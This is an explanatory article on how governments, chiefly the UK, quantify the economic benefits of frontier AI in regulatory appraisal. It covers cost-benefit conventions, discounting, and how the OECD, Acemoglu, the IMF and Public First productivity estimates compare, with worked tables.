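# How governments quantify the benefits of frontier AI when weighing them against its risks

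## What governments weigh and the terms they use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them at great expense, and many other firms build them into products. Governments hope these models will raise economic growth, improve public services and speed up research on health and climate. They also fear that someone could use the models to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or that the models could behave in ways their developers did not intend. A government considering a rule for frontier AI has to weigh the possible benefits against the risks, and it usually tries to quantify at least part of this comparison.

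Suppose a minister is considering a draft rule that would make developers test each new model for dangerous abilities and withhold any model that fails. To judge whether the rule is worthwhile, the minister needs to know how much harm to expect without it and how much of that harm the tests would prevent. The minister also needs to know what the rule would require in staff and computing time from developers and inspectors from the state, and what the public would lose when a useful model arrives late or not at all. The most prominent number available is often an estimate of what AI as a whole may add to the economy by some future year. Even a very good estimate of that kind would leave most of these questions unanswered.

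### Three documents with benefit figures in them

Governments publish figures for the benefits of AI in three kinds of document: national strategies, impact assessments and productivity forecasts. These have different purposes, so a number that is reasonable in one can mislead in another.

In a national strategy, a government sets out a goal, such as making the country a leader in AI, and argues for it. A large figure helps to show that the goal is worth having. The drafters do not have to compare that figure with one for another goal, and in British practice later appraisals may not test it either. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual for appraising policies and public spending, places policies above portfolios, programmes and projects in a hierarchy where each level takes its objectives from the one above. In the manual's own example, officials who choose a signalling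 system for a new railway do not have to make the case for the railway again. This is sensible for railways, but applied to AI it would let officials who appraise a training scheme or a computing centre take the strategy's growth goal as given.

An impact assessment is a document in which officials compare the costs and benefits of policy options before a decision. In Britain, a regulatory impact assessment should accompany new legislation when ministers lay it before Parliament. Officials use it to explain why the government should act, show which regulatory and non-regulatory options they considered, and identify the main costs and benefits.

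Economists use productivity and growth forecasts to estimate where the economy is heading, not what a particular rule would do to it. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and over long periods it largely determines how fast living standards can rise. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, covers productivity alongside potential output and labour supply in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, calls economic and fiscal forecasts a critical part of the budget process. Ingham (2026), in *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*, reported that the consultancy EY had raised its forecast of British growth in 2026 from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, citing investment in AI, and that it thought the technology could add £50 billion by 2030.

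Strategies and forecasts usually measure benefits in GDP or gross value added (GVA), which is the value of output minus the inputs used up in making it. But the UK government tells officials not to consider changes in GDP or GVA when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to have a visible effect on the whole economy and differences in GDP between options generally cannot be estimated credibly. Officials may still use GDP in the research behind a policy and in stating its objectives. So a government can use a growth figure to help decide that it wants more AI, but should not rely on one to choose which rule to adopt.

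AI may well be an exception to the first reason, since it could be large enough to move GDP by itself. The second reason would still apply, because someone would have to show how GDP under a testing rule would differ from GDP without one. The guidance allows for "transformational change", meaning a radical and permanent change in how something works, but officials who expect it must set out their assumptions and support them with evidence.

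### How officials add up the effects

The British method is a convenient example because its manual is detailed and current. The White House budget office issued a new version of the American counterpart, Circular A-4, in 2023, but rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Officials begin with the counterfactual, which is what would happen without the policy, and measure the policy's effects against it. The British term is "business as usual", and it includes whatever companies would do on their own. Frontier developers already test their models to some extent and would presumably continue. If a rule requires a test that a company would have run anyway, neither the expense of that test nor the safety it brings is an effect of the rule. Economists call such outcomes "deadweight" and the outcomes that a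 policy does cause "additional". The UK government warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive, and underestimating them does the reverse. The counterfactual is hard to estimate for frontier AI because it depends on what models will be able to do in several years and what their developers would choose to do about it.

Next, officials monetise as many effects as they can, which means giving each one a value in money so that it can be added to the total. They should count any effect they cannot monetise in some other unit or, failing that, describe it in words. According to the manual, officials can generally monetise wages and greenhouse gas emissions, for example, but not national security. This matters for AI because many of the hoped-for gains are higher output and wages, while several of the most serious fears concern national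 security. Under the guidance, officials should also make a "balanced judgement" that takes in the unmonetised effects, but people are likely to remember the total, which excludes those effects.

The effects also arrive at different times, so officials discount them, giving less weight to later years. As Parashuraman explained for Reuters, the Treasury treats £100 today as worth more than the promise of £100 in future. The main British rate was 3.5 per cent a year until the autumn of 2026, when the government lowered it to 3 per cent. The University of York (2026), in *Treasury updates 25-year-old investment rule following University of York review*, described this as the first significant change to discounting in a quarter of a century. The change followed an independent review by the economists Freeman and Groom (2026), *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Discounting at 3 per cent means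 dividing by 1.03 for each year of waiting, so £100 in ten years' time counts as about £74 now, up from £71 at the old rate.

Net present value is the sum of future benefits minus costs, with later years discounted. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost developers £50 million immediately and prevent £20 million of harm in each of the following three years.

| £ million | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
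|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to developers | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Harm avoided | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Discount factor at 3% | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.915 | |
| Present value | −50.0 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 6.6 |

The rule's benefits exceed its costs by £10 million before discounting. Discounting reduces this to a net present value of £6.6 million, which is still positive, so on these numbers the rule is worth having.

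Two conventions limit which of AI's future effects appear in such a table. The UK government's standard period for assessing regulations is ten years, so the analysis would normally leave out a benefit or disaster in year fifteen. Officials can agree a different period with the Treasury, and the manual lists nuclear waste, vaccination and research among the cases where they should discuss doing so. The manual also defines social value as value to UK residents. Read literally, this means that if a British rule helped prevent a worldwide catastrophe, the analysis would count only the harm avoided for UK residents.

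### Why AI's benefits become a cost

In a regulatory analysis, officials assess the costs and benefits of a rule, not of AI itself, so the usual labels are reversed. Harm from AI that the rule prevents counts as a benefit. Any benefits of AI that the rule prevents or delays are forgone benefits, which count as a cost along with developers' spending on compliance. If a government later proposes to repeal or postpone the rule, the AI benefits it would recover count as benefits of the proposal, and any additional harm counts as a cost.

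The table above omits forgone benefits. Suppose the tests also delay some useful products, which loses the public £3 million a year. The net gain in years one to three falls from £20 million to £17 million a year, and the net present value drops from plus £6.6 million to minus £1.9 million, so the rule's costs now exceed its benefits. The net present value turns negative once the forgone benefit passes about £2.3 million a year, a threshold that British officials call a switching value. When nobody can put a credible number on the harm, analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk a rule must remove for its benefits to equal its costs.

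The outcome in this example depends on a fairly small number that is also the hardest one to observe. A company can report what it spent on testing, but there is no record of a product that never appeared or an accident that never happened. The two large entries in the analysis of a frontier rule, lost products and avoided harm, therefore have to be estimated. The compliance cost is the easiest to document, though it is probably the least interesting of the three.

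The reversal can also interfere with rules of caution that work well elsewhere. British officials must correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to assume too much will go well, by raising their estimates of costs and lowering their estimates of benefits. This helps offset excessive optimism about a project such as a new road. But if officials applied the correction mechanically to an AI safety rule, they would lower the estimate of harm avoided and raise the estimate of AI benefits forgone, which would make a hopeful forecast of AI's contribution even more hopeful. A careful analyst would notice this and adjust each estimate on its merits.

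Some of a developer's losses are not costs to society. A fine moves money from the company to the state, and under the UK government's guidance such transfers either cancel out or are left out of the calculation. A rule may also increase the benefits of AI. If hospitals or banks hold back from using models because they do not trust them, credible testing could lead them to adopt the models sooner, and the gain would count as a benefit.

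### AI's total benefit and the change that a rule makes

Write *B* for the benefits of AI and *H* for the harm it does, with a subscript 0 for the world without the rule and 1 for the world with it. If *C* is the cost of compliance and enforcement, then

net benefit of the rule = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) − (*B*₀ − *B*₁) − *C*.

The calculation counts only the changes that a rule causes. If a rule leaves the benefits of AI unchanged, *B*₀ and *B*₁ cancel, and the decision is the same whether AI is worth £5 billion or £500 billion. Likewise, the benefit of a safety rule is the damage it prevents, not all the damage that AI might do.

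Suppose, for illustration, that EY's £50 billion were a yearly sum, that a tenth of it depended on the newest frontier models, and that a testing rule delayed those models by three months. The forgone benefit would be a one-off £50 billion × 0.1 × 0.25, or £1.25 billion. That could be enough to justify rejecting a rule that prevented little harm, but it is only one fortieth of the headline figure a minister would have seen. Even £1.25 billion is probably too high, because users would spend those three months using the previous model or a competitor's, and would lose only the difference in quality.

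The total benefit still matters. For a given share and a given delay, the forgone benefit is proportional to the total, and under an outright ban on AI the difference between options would nearly equal the total. The UK government asks officials to present the costs and benefits of each option in absolute terms, and to include business as usual as an option, so that readers can see the starting point. The decision still depends on the differences between options.

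Most official benefit figures, including the United Kingdom's £140 billion, cover AI of every kind. Such totals can include bank fraud detection, delivery scheduling and the reading of medical scans, much of which runs on modest, specialised systems. Rules on frontier models usually apply above some threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and only a few developers reach it. The economic effect of these rules could still be large, because thousands of businesses may depend on one developer's model. To estimate the benefit lost to a rule, an analyst needs to know what share of the total gains depends on frontier models and how much of that share the rule would delay or prevent. Without those two numbers, the total provides little more than an upper limit on the lost benefit.

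How far a minister should rely on the benefit figures depends first on how robust they are, which means where they come from, what their authors assumed, and how much they move when an assumption changes. It also depends on whether officials hold the evidence for AI's benefits to the same standard as the evidence for its risks. Unequal rigour, meaning a stricter standard of evidence for one side than for the other, could bias decisions in either direction. A government will tend to regulate too little if it accepts a consultancy's growth forecast but demands proof of danger, and too much if it accepts a frightening scenario without a probability but demands documented gains.

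## How the OECD turns task experiments into a national growth rate

Most recent estimates of what AI will add to growth start with experiments on individual tasks. Researchers compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't, and economists then scale the measured saving up to a whole economy. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an estimate of this kind for the G7. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per worker would be about 4 per cent higher than without AI at the low end of that range and 14 per cent higher at the high end. A later section covers how British officials have converted the OECD's rate into pounds.

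Four staff economists produced the estimate, which does not necessarily represent the OECD's official view. It describes what AI could contribute under stated assumptions and is not a forecast, as Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) explained in *AI Meets Trade*, a follow-up that covers more countries. They warned readers not to simply add the result to existing growth projections, which usually allow for some technological progress already. A finance ministry that added 0.4 points to its own forecast would probably count part of the gain twice.

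### The formula and a worked example

For each sector of the economy, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain in sector *i* = *m* × *e*ᵢ × Δ*a*

Here *m* is the average saving when a worker uses AI for a suitable task. Exposure, *e*ᵢ, is the share of the sector's tasks that AI could speed up, and Δ*a* is the rise in the share of firms using AI over ten years. The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The national gain is the sum over all sectors, with each sector weighted by its share *s*ᵢ of the economy's value added:

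national TFP gain = Σ *s*ᵢ × *m* × *e*ᵢ × Δ*a*

The economists then multiply the TFP gain by 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity, which they express as a yearly rate. In the June 2025 paper, they used the expected level of adoption in 2034 instead of the rise in adoption, so their estimate also includes gains from firms that already used AI at the start.

The OECD paper set *m* at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experimental results. For exposure, it estimated that AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, software and law, and about 10 to 30 per cent in manual sectors such as farming and construction. The low end of each range is for language models as they were in 2023, and the high end is for the same models with additional software built on top. Knowledge-intensive services make up about 23 per cent of the British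 economy, one of the highest shares in the G7.

A simplified three-sector version shows how the numbers combine. The 10 per cent weight for manual sectors and the table's entries for "everything else" are illustrative round numbers.

| Sector | Share of economy | Exposure, 2023 models | Exposure, with added software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-intensive services | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Manual sectors | 10% | 10% | 30% |
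| Everything else | 67% | 30% | 45% |
| Weighted average | | 33% | 52% |

In the slow case, 30 per cent of firms use AI after ten years, and the TFP gain is 0.30 × 0.33 × 0.30, or about 3 per cent over the decade.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per task | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average exposure | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| Adoption after ten years | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 3.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
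| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Labour productivity gain per year, in points | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.35 |

The slow and fast results are close to the published 0.4 and 1.3. The fast result is about three times the slow one because adoption doubles and average exposure rises by more than half. The saving per task and the 1.5 multiplier are the same in every column, so the range of 0.4 to 1.3 does not reflect uncertainty in those two inputs. Replacing the 30 per cent figure with the 14 per cent gain that researchers found in customer service would lower the range to roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

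### Why the savings add up

To get from sectors to the whole economy, the OECD relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose legal services make up 5 per cent of the economy, and AI lets law firms give the same advice with 10 per cent less labour and capital. The resources they release are worth 0.5 per cent of GDP. If market prices reflect what those resources can produce elsewhere, the economy can produce about 0.5 per cent more. Hulten showed that multiplying a sector's weight in the economy by its productivity gain gives the effect on total output, and that the effects of different sectors can be added together.

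The theorem leaves out the reshuffling that follows, as clients buy more legal advice and some lawyers change jobs. In an efficient economy, the last pound of resources already earns the same in every use, so moving a small amount from one use to another adds almost nothing to the direct saving. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so the gain in TFP is the share of GDP spent on the affected tasks times the average cost saving on them.

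Two conditions matter for AI. The economy must already be reasonably efficient, since a monopoly, for example, can make prices differ from the real value of resources. The change must also be small. A 1 per cent saving hardly alters the relative size of sectors, but if AI made legal advice nearly free, the weight of 5 per cent would soon be out of date. In the 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues dealt with large changes by feeding the sector gains into a model of world trade in small steps and recalculating prices and weights after each one.

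### How the same method produces a much lower estimate

The OECD economists adapted their framework from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, whose own estimate for the United States is much lower. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) puts the increase in TFP at less than 0.66 per cent over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the slow case above and about a fourteenth of the fast one.

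His inputs explain the gap. He took an average labour saving of 27 per cent from the experiments, which is close to the OECD's 30 per cent, but applied it only to the labour part of a task's cost. That leaves a saving of about 14.4 per cent of total cost. He put exposure at about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, a share he borrowed from a study of computer vision. Changing one input at a time turns the slow British example into Acemoglu's figure:

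| Change | Saving per task | Exposure | Adoption | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case above | 30% | 33% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Apply the saving to labour costs only | 14.4% | 33% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Lower exposure | 14.4% | 20% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Lower adoption | 14.4% | 20% | 23% | 0.66% |

About half of the gap (in proportional terms) comes from the first change, which is more about accounting than technology. Filippucci and colleagues reason that someone who finishes a report sooner also frees the desk and the computer, so the saving applies to capital as well, whereas Acemoglu leaves the capital cost unchanged. The right approach probably depends on the job. A consultancy that needs fewer hours per report may well rent less office space, but a hospital does not need fewer scanners because a radiologist writes up the results faster.

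Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani made one of the best-known high estimates in 2023. They thought AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years once adoption was widespread. They drew on studies of whole firms, which had found larger gains than Acemoglu's task-by-task arithmetic implies.

| Estimate | Covers | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
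|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | about 0.1 |
| OECD, 2024 | United States | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | United Kingdom and United States | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| OECD, 2026, central case | OECD countries | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | about 1.5 |

The 2024 row comes from *Miracle or Myth?*, in which OECD economists first set out this version of the method. In a 2025 estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon and Smetters concluded that AI could affect about 10 per cent of US GDP in the short run and 15 per cent over two decades. The International Center for Law & Economics describes their estimate as a middle one. The comparable share, exposure times adoption, is under 5 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation, 10 per cent in the slow case above and 31 per cent in the fast one.

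The estimates in the middle of the table are less independent than they look. The OECD produced three of them with one method, and Acemoglu and the OECD took their exposure scores from the same study. This matters when a government averages published estimates, as Australia's Productivity Commission did.

### The experiments and the exposure scores

The experiments behind the 30 per cent do not all use the same measure. The customer service study measured how many problems support staff solved per hour, which rose by 14 per cent. In a coding experiment, programmers each wrote the same small web server, and those with an AI assistant took about 56 per cent less time. Someone who needs 56 per cent less time can more than double their output per hour, so the two results are further apart than they look.

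Writing a small program from scratch also suits AI unusually well. Much real programming takes place inside large existing systems, where someone has to check that new code breaks nothing. Filippucci and colleagues recognised that experiments may favour tasks where AI is especially effective, so they chose a cautious figure of 30 per cent. Acemoglu was more pessimistic, arguing that savings would be smaller on tasks where success is hard to define. This adjustment lowered his upper limit to about 0.53 per cent.

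Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the figure some support. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, the source of the high estimate, had found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses. So 30 per cent looks reasonable where companies have found a good use for AI, but applying it to every exposed task in banking, law and publishing is doubtful.

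The exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, an American database, and had people judge whether a language model could make each task at least 50 per cent faster. They also had GPT-4 judge the tasks, but the OECD economists used the human ratings because GPT-4's varied somewhat with the wording of the prompt.

The raters predicted time savings without observing any. A high score for finance is therefore no evidence that banks have become more productive, and a task that AI can do quickly may still need a person to check the result. The scores also describe American jobs as they were before workers adapted to AI. The most important choice for the OECD figure may be whether to count additional software. Counting it is enough on its own to raise the weighted average in the example from 33 to 52 per cent, and the national gain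 rises in proportion.

### The adoption curves

To project adoption, the OECD economists looked at how fast earlier technologies spread in the United States. Ten years after each one became easy to use, electricity had reached 23 per cent of firms, and computers and the internet about 40 per cent. Mobile phones had reached about 60 per cent of individuals (no data existed for firms). The economists based their slow, medium and fast scenarios on these three histories, in that order.

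Each country then starts from its current position on an S-shaped curve, along which adoption rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. British data were missing or too different from those of other countries, so Filippucci and colleagues estimated Britain's current rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The projected 30 to 60 per cent for 2034 therefore starts from an estimate rather than a survey figure.

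The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as adoption. In 2024 about 14 per cent of European firms used AI for some purpose, but only about 3 per cent used it in their core business, such as making goods or providing services. The OECD economists sensibly chose the stricter measure, but their formula counts a firm that has adopted AI as using it for all its exposed tasks. If such firms used AI for only half of those tasks, the gain would be half as large.

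Firms may not be close to that yet. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived. But according to official figures, business adoption rose by about 50 per cent between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that continuing on such a path would bring adoption to about 60 per cent in ten years, the level in their fast scenario. They kept the medium scenario as their main case because firms would still need to invest in data and skills and reorganise their work.

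### Bottlenecks and the step to labour productivity

A firm that speeds up one stage of its work may just wait longer at the next. If architects draw plans twice as fast but the planning office and the builders work at the old speed, few extra houses get built. The same can happen across sectors. When AI makes software and legal services cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on care or restaurant meals, where productivity rises slowly. Those slow sectors then make up a larger share of the economy and hold back overall productivity growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the risks to its estimates. International trade eases the problem somewhat, because a country can export what it makes efficiently and import the rest.

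The formula also depends on displaced workers finding other work. The OECD economists hold the share of people in work constant, a common simplification over ten years. If AI saved a third of a clerk's time and that time went unused, the task would cost less but the country would not produce more.

The final step, from TFP to labour productivity, raises the estimate by half. When workers become more productive, investment in equipment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more of it, and output per worker rises further. In the standard growth model, labour productivity in the long run grows by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, so a labour share of two thirds gives a multiplier of 1.5. Filippucci and colleagues call this a simplistic assumption.

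The survey of US executives gives a reason to doubt it. According to a column on the survey for the Japanese research institute RIETI, most firms using AI rent it from upstream providers and invest little capital of their own. The investment is instead in the providers' data centres. Britain would rent much of its AI from American companies, so part of the extra capital may be abroad. Without any extra capital per worker, the British range would be about 0.3 to 0.9 points instead of 0.4 to 1.3.

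### What the method leaves out

The task method counts existing work that becomes cheaper. It has no term for a new medicine, a new kind of company, or a discovery that makes later discoveries easier. These omitted benefits could be very large. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains executives reported seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from the cost cutting that the method measures.

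Faster research matters most over long periods because it can raise the growth rate itself, whereas a one-time saving on office work raises the level of output and then stops adding to growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope. They find this encouraging for productivity, but note that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see signs that AI is already speeding up research, citing protein research and the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

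Filippucci and colleagues also leave out the cost of producing AI, possible energy shortages, and losses from misuse such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, so their figure is a gross benefit. That suits a government that estimates the risks separately, but an official who took 0.4 to 1.3 points as the net effect of AI would be leaving out the risks.

### Why the estimates cannot price a better model

The fast scenario is named for how quickly firms adopt AI. Every scenario assumes that AI has the capabilities of 2023 language models, with or without additional software, up to 2034. The OECD economists regard the version with added software as a rough allowance for progress, but they do not model AI that can do tasks no 2023 system could do, or that can do tasks already exposed to AI at a much lower cost.

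So the method cannot show what a country would lose if a rule delayed the next frontier model. In the notation of the previous section, *B*₀ and *B*₁ would be identical, because no part of the calculated benefit depends on that model. Any loss from the delay falls outside the calculation. Officials who used the OECD rate as the benefit at stake in a testing rule would wrongly credit future models with gains that the OECD economists attribute to existing ones. The estimate is much more relevant to a policy that changes adoption, such as a training programme or a rule on how hospitals may use AI.

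An analyst could extend the method to a rule that held back new models. If a new generation of models raised average exposure from 52 to 62 per cent, the medium case would gain another 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 1.2 per cent of TFP over the decade, and the rule would put part of that gain at risk. The ten-point increase is hard to estimate because someone would have to rate the tasks again for a model that did not yet exist. They would also have to guess how much of the improvement firms could get from a competitor in the meantime.

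The OECD figures may be too low, mainly because they assume a fixed level of AI capability. Another OECD paper, *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), describes four plausible outcomes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Even if progress stalls, AI would stay at about its 2026 level, which is already well above its 2023 level. Carollo and colleagues cite research showing that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. Either change would raise the exposure or the saving per task, and cheaper models should also speed up adoption.

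It is hard to say how much higher the figures should be. Bottlenecks would matter more as AI improved, because the work it could not do would take up a growing share of time and cost. If AI did half of all work for free and the other half could not be sped up, output could at most double. But the method is designed for small savings on a fixed list of tasks, so it would not suit a system that could do nearly all cognitive work, including research. Some economists think such a system would make growth accelerate from year to year. The OECD range covers neither possibility, so it does not show the limits of what AI could do.

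### What the productivity data show so far

The measured evidence comes mostly from the United States, where AI companies and investment are concentrated. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, assessed it in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November 2026. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, building and equipping data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect was small because about three quarters of the additional spending went on imports. Rising share prices, which make people richer and lead them to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent.

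Furman's figures measure the extra demand created when companies build data centres and shareholders spend more, not a gain in productivity. Much of that demand could disappear if the boom ended. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and discussed it separately. He believes AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The OECD economists estimate the productivity gain from people using AI at work.

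US productivity growth has picked up. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the economist Syverson (2026) writes that there is convincing evidence that AI raises productivity in some business settings, but that nobody can yet be sure of an effect on the whole economy. Syverson considers an increase from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year, which would make GDP per person 7 per cent higher after a decade if it lasted, and finds that the timing fits poorly with AI as the initial cause. Carollo and colleagues agree that most of the increase began before generative AI spread.

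*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more favourable reading of the figures, in which productivity growth doubled in 2025 and firms are starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI. Under this "J-curve" argument, companies first spend time and money learning to use a technology, which holds productivity down, and the gains appear later. But *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent technology boom vanishes once the data are adjusted for business-cycle effects, such as how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

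The task method predicts higher TFP first, and higher labour productivity as a consequence. Fortune (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers had found solid gains in labour productivity but little significant growth in TFP since a surge after the pandemic. One would not expect this gap if savings from office tasks were already raising TFP across the economy. However, a similar gap appeared in the computer boom of the 1990s, so it does not rule out a later effect from AI.

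The weak results are nevertheless compatible with the OECD's numbers. About 4 per cent of US firms used AI in their core business in 2024. If that share grew by half the following year, as business adoption did generally, it rose by two percentage points. With the exposure figures from the British example, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for that year, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide. Acemoglu's estimate would imply less than 0.1 per cent. The US data up to late 2026 cannot reliably distinguish between the two estimates, but they make it unlikely that AI alone explains an acceleration of 0.7 points.

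Information technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, its best decade. It added much less in Europe, where firms were slower to adopt it. To reach 1.3 points a year, the top of the range estimated for Britain, the country would have to gain about as much from AI as the United States did from computers and the internet in that decade.

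## The United Kingdom's figures of £47 billion, £400 billion and £140 billion

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the British government published three figures for what AI could add to the economy: £47 billion a year, £400 billion by 2030 and up to £140 billion a year. Only the £140 billion comes from the OECD range. The £47 billion is based on an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the £400 billion on a consultancy's report for Google. The three figures use different measures. On a common measure, the £47 billion implies about twice as much extra output in 2030 as the £140 billion.

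### The £47 billion

*Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI*, a UK government press release of 13 January 2025, cites an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if Britain fully embraced it. The press release puts the value of these gains at "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade.

The estimate comes from a short box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024. The IMF economist Tavares put the British gain at 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year and described two scenarios from a model of the British economy. In the more modest one, AI mainly helps people in jobs where it supports workers rather than taking over their work, and output rises by almost 10 per cent. The other adds a general rise in productivity, which brings the increase in output to 16 per cent. Most of the gain arrives in the first decade. Spread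 evenly over ten years, the two results come to roughly 0.9 and 1.5 per cent a year, so the government's figure appears to be the more optimistic scenario.

Tavares expected large gains for Britain because of its good digital infrastructure, skilled workforce, strong innovation and regulatory framework. In the model, incomes rose by 2 per cent for low earners and almost 14 per cent for high earners, which increased inequality. The press release mentioned "more money in the pockets of working people" but not how unequally the gains were distributed.

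The government gave no calculation for the £47 billion, but it is easy to guess. It equals 1.5 per cent of £3.1 trillion, a plausible average size for the British economy over the decade. That would make it the output AI adds in each successive year, on top of what it added in earlier years:

| Years of AI growth | Extra output that year, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | £47 billion |
| 2 | £94 billion |
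| 6 | £282 billion |
| 10 | £470 billion |

The last row is about 15 per cent of £3.1 trillion, close to the 16 per cent in the IMF scenario. The £47 billion could also mean the average gain in annual output over the decade. If the gain built up steadily, AI would then add only about £8.5 billion a year, or less than 0.3 points of growth, which doesn't fit a claim of 1.5 points. So the gain almost certainly grows by £47 billion each year and reaches £470 billion by year ten, though few readers of the press release would have guessed this. The lower IMF scenario, converted in the same way, gives about £28 billion a year.

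The IMF has since published a lower estimate. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will raise British output by about 3 per cent after five years and 8 per cent after ten. That is slightly under 0.8 per cent a year, about half the rate that ministers quoted and below the bottom of the 2024 range. Total factor productivity is projected to rise by only 1.4 per cent over the decade, and the rest of the gain comes from extra investment. Even this projection assumes that the government fixes Britain's problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing firms. Bellon and colleagues add that some of the extra output may not be British, because firms will buy AI services from foreign providers.

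### The £400 billion

On the same day as the press release, the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford wrote that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote cites Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023). Google commissioned that report, which readers of the Action Plan could infer only from the title in the footnote.

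The consultancy Public First started with about 17,000 work tasks from the American database of occupations used by the studies in the previous section. It had a language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance and frequency in each job, calculated the share of each occupation that AI could automate, and matched American occupations to British ones. It assumed, based on the history of earlier technologies, that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years.

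This is a reasonable way to estimate exposure, although the OECD economists preferred human ratings. But an outsider cannot reproduce the step from exposure to £400 billion, because Public First's description of its method does not specify how much time AI saves on an exposed task or how much of the effect arrives by 2030. Public First assumes the full effect would come between 2033 and 2043, so the 2030 figure depends heavily on the shape of the adoption curve.

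Public First equated the £400 billion with annual growth of 2.6 per cent. Britain's GVA was £2,568 billion in 2024, so £400 billion is about 16 per cent of it, or roughly six years of growth at that rate. If all of that growth is due to AI, AI would be adding twice as much each year as in the OECD's fast scenario, and well over what computers and the internet added in America's best decade.

The consultancy's other work also suggests a lower number. *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a later Public First report for Microsoft, estimated that AI could add £550 billion to GDP by 2035, and this time described the adoption curve, an S-shape lasting 20 years from 2022. If the gain grew in a straight line from zero in 2022, it would reach about £340 billion in 2030. An S-curve with its midpoint in 2032 gives less, perhaps £200 billion to £280 billion depending on its steepness. Public First called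 the £550 billion a "plausible central estimate" and acknowledged significant uncertainty about adoption. It also calculated that if AI took five years longer to spread, the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller. That estimate is closer to what a regulator needs than any headline total, but it assumes a delay to every kind of AI throughout the economy, and a testing rule for frontier models would cause far less delay than that.

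The Google report seems careless with its round numbers. It estimated that £400 billion of growth would raise an extra £200 billion for public services. Elsewhere it estimated that an economy 16 per cent larger, which is about the same amount of growth, would raise just over £150 billion.

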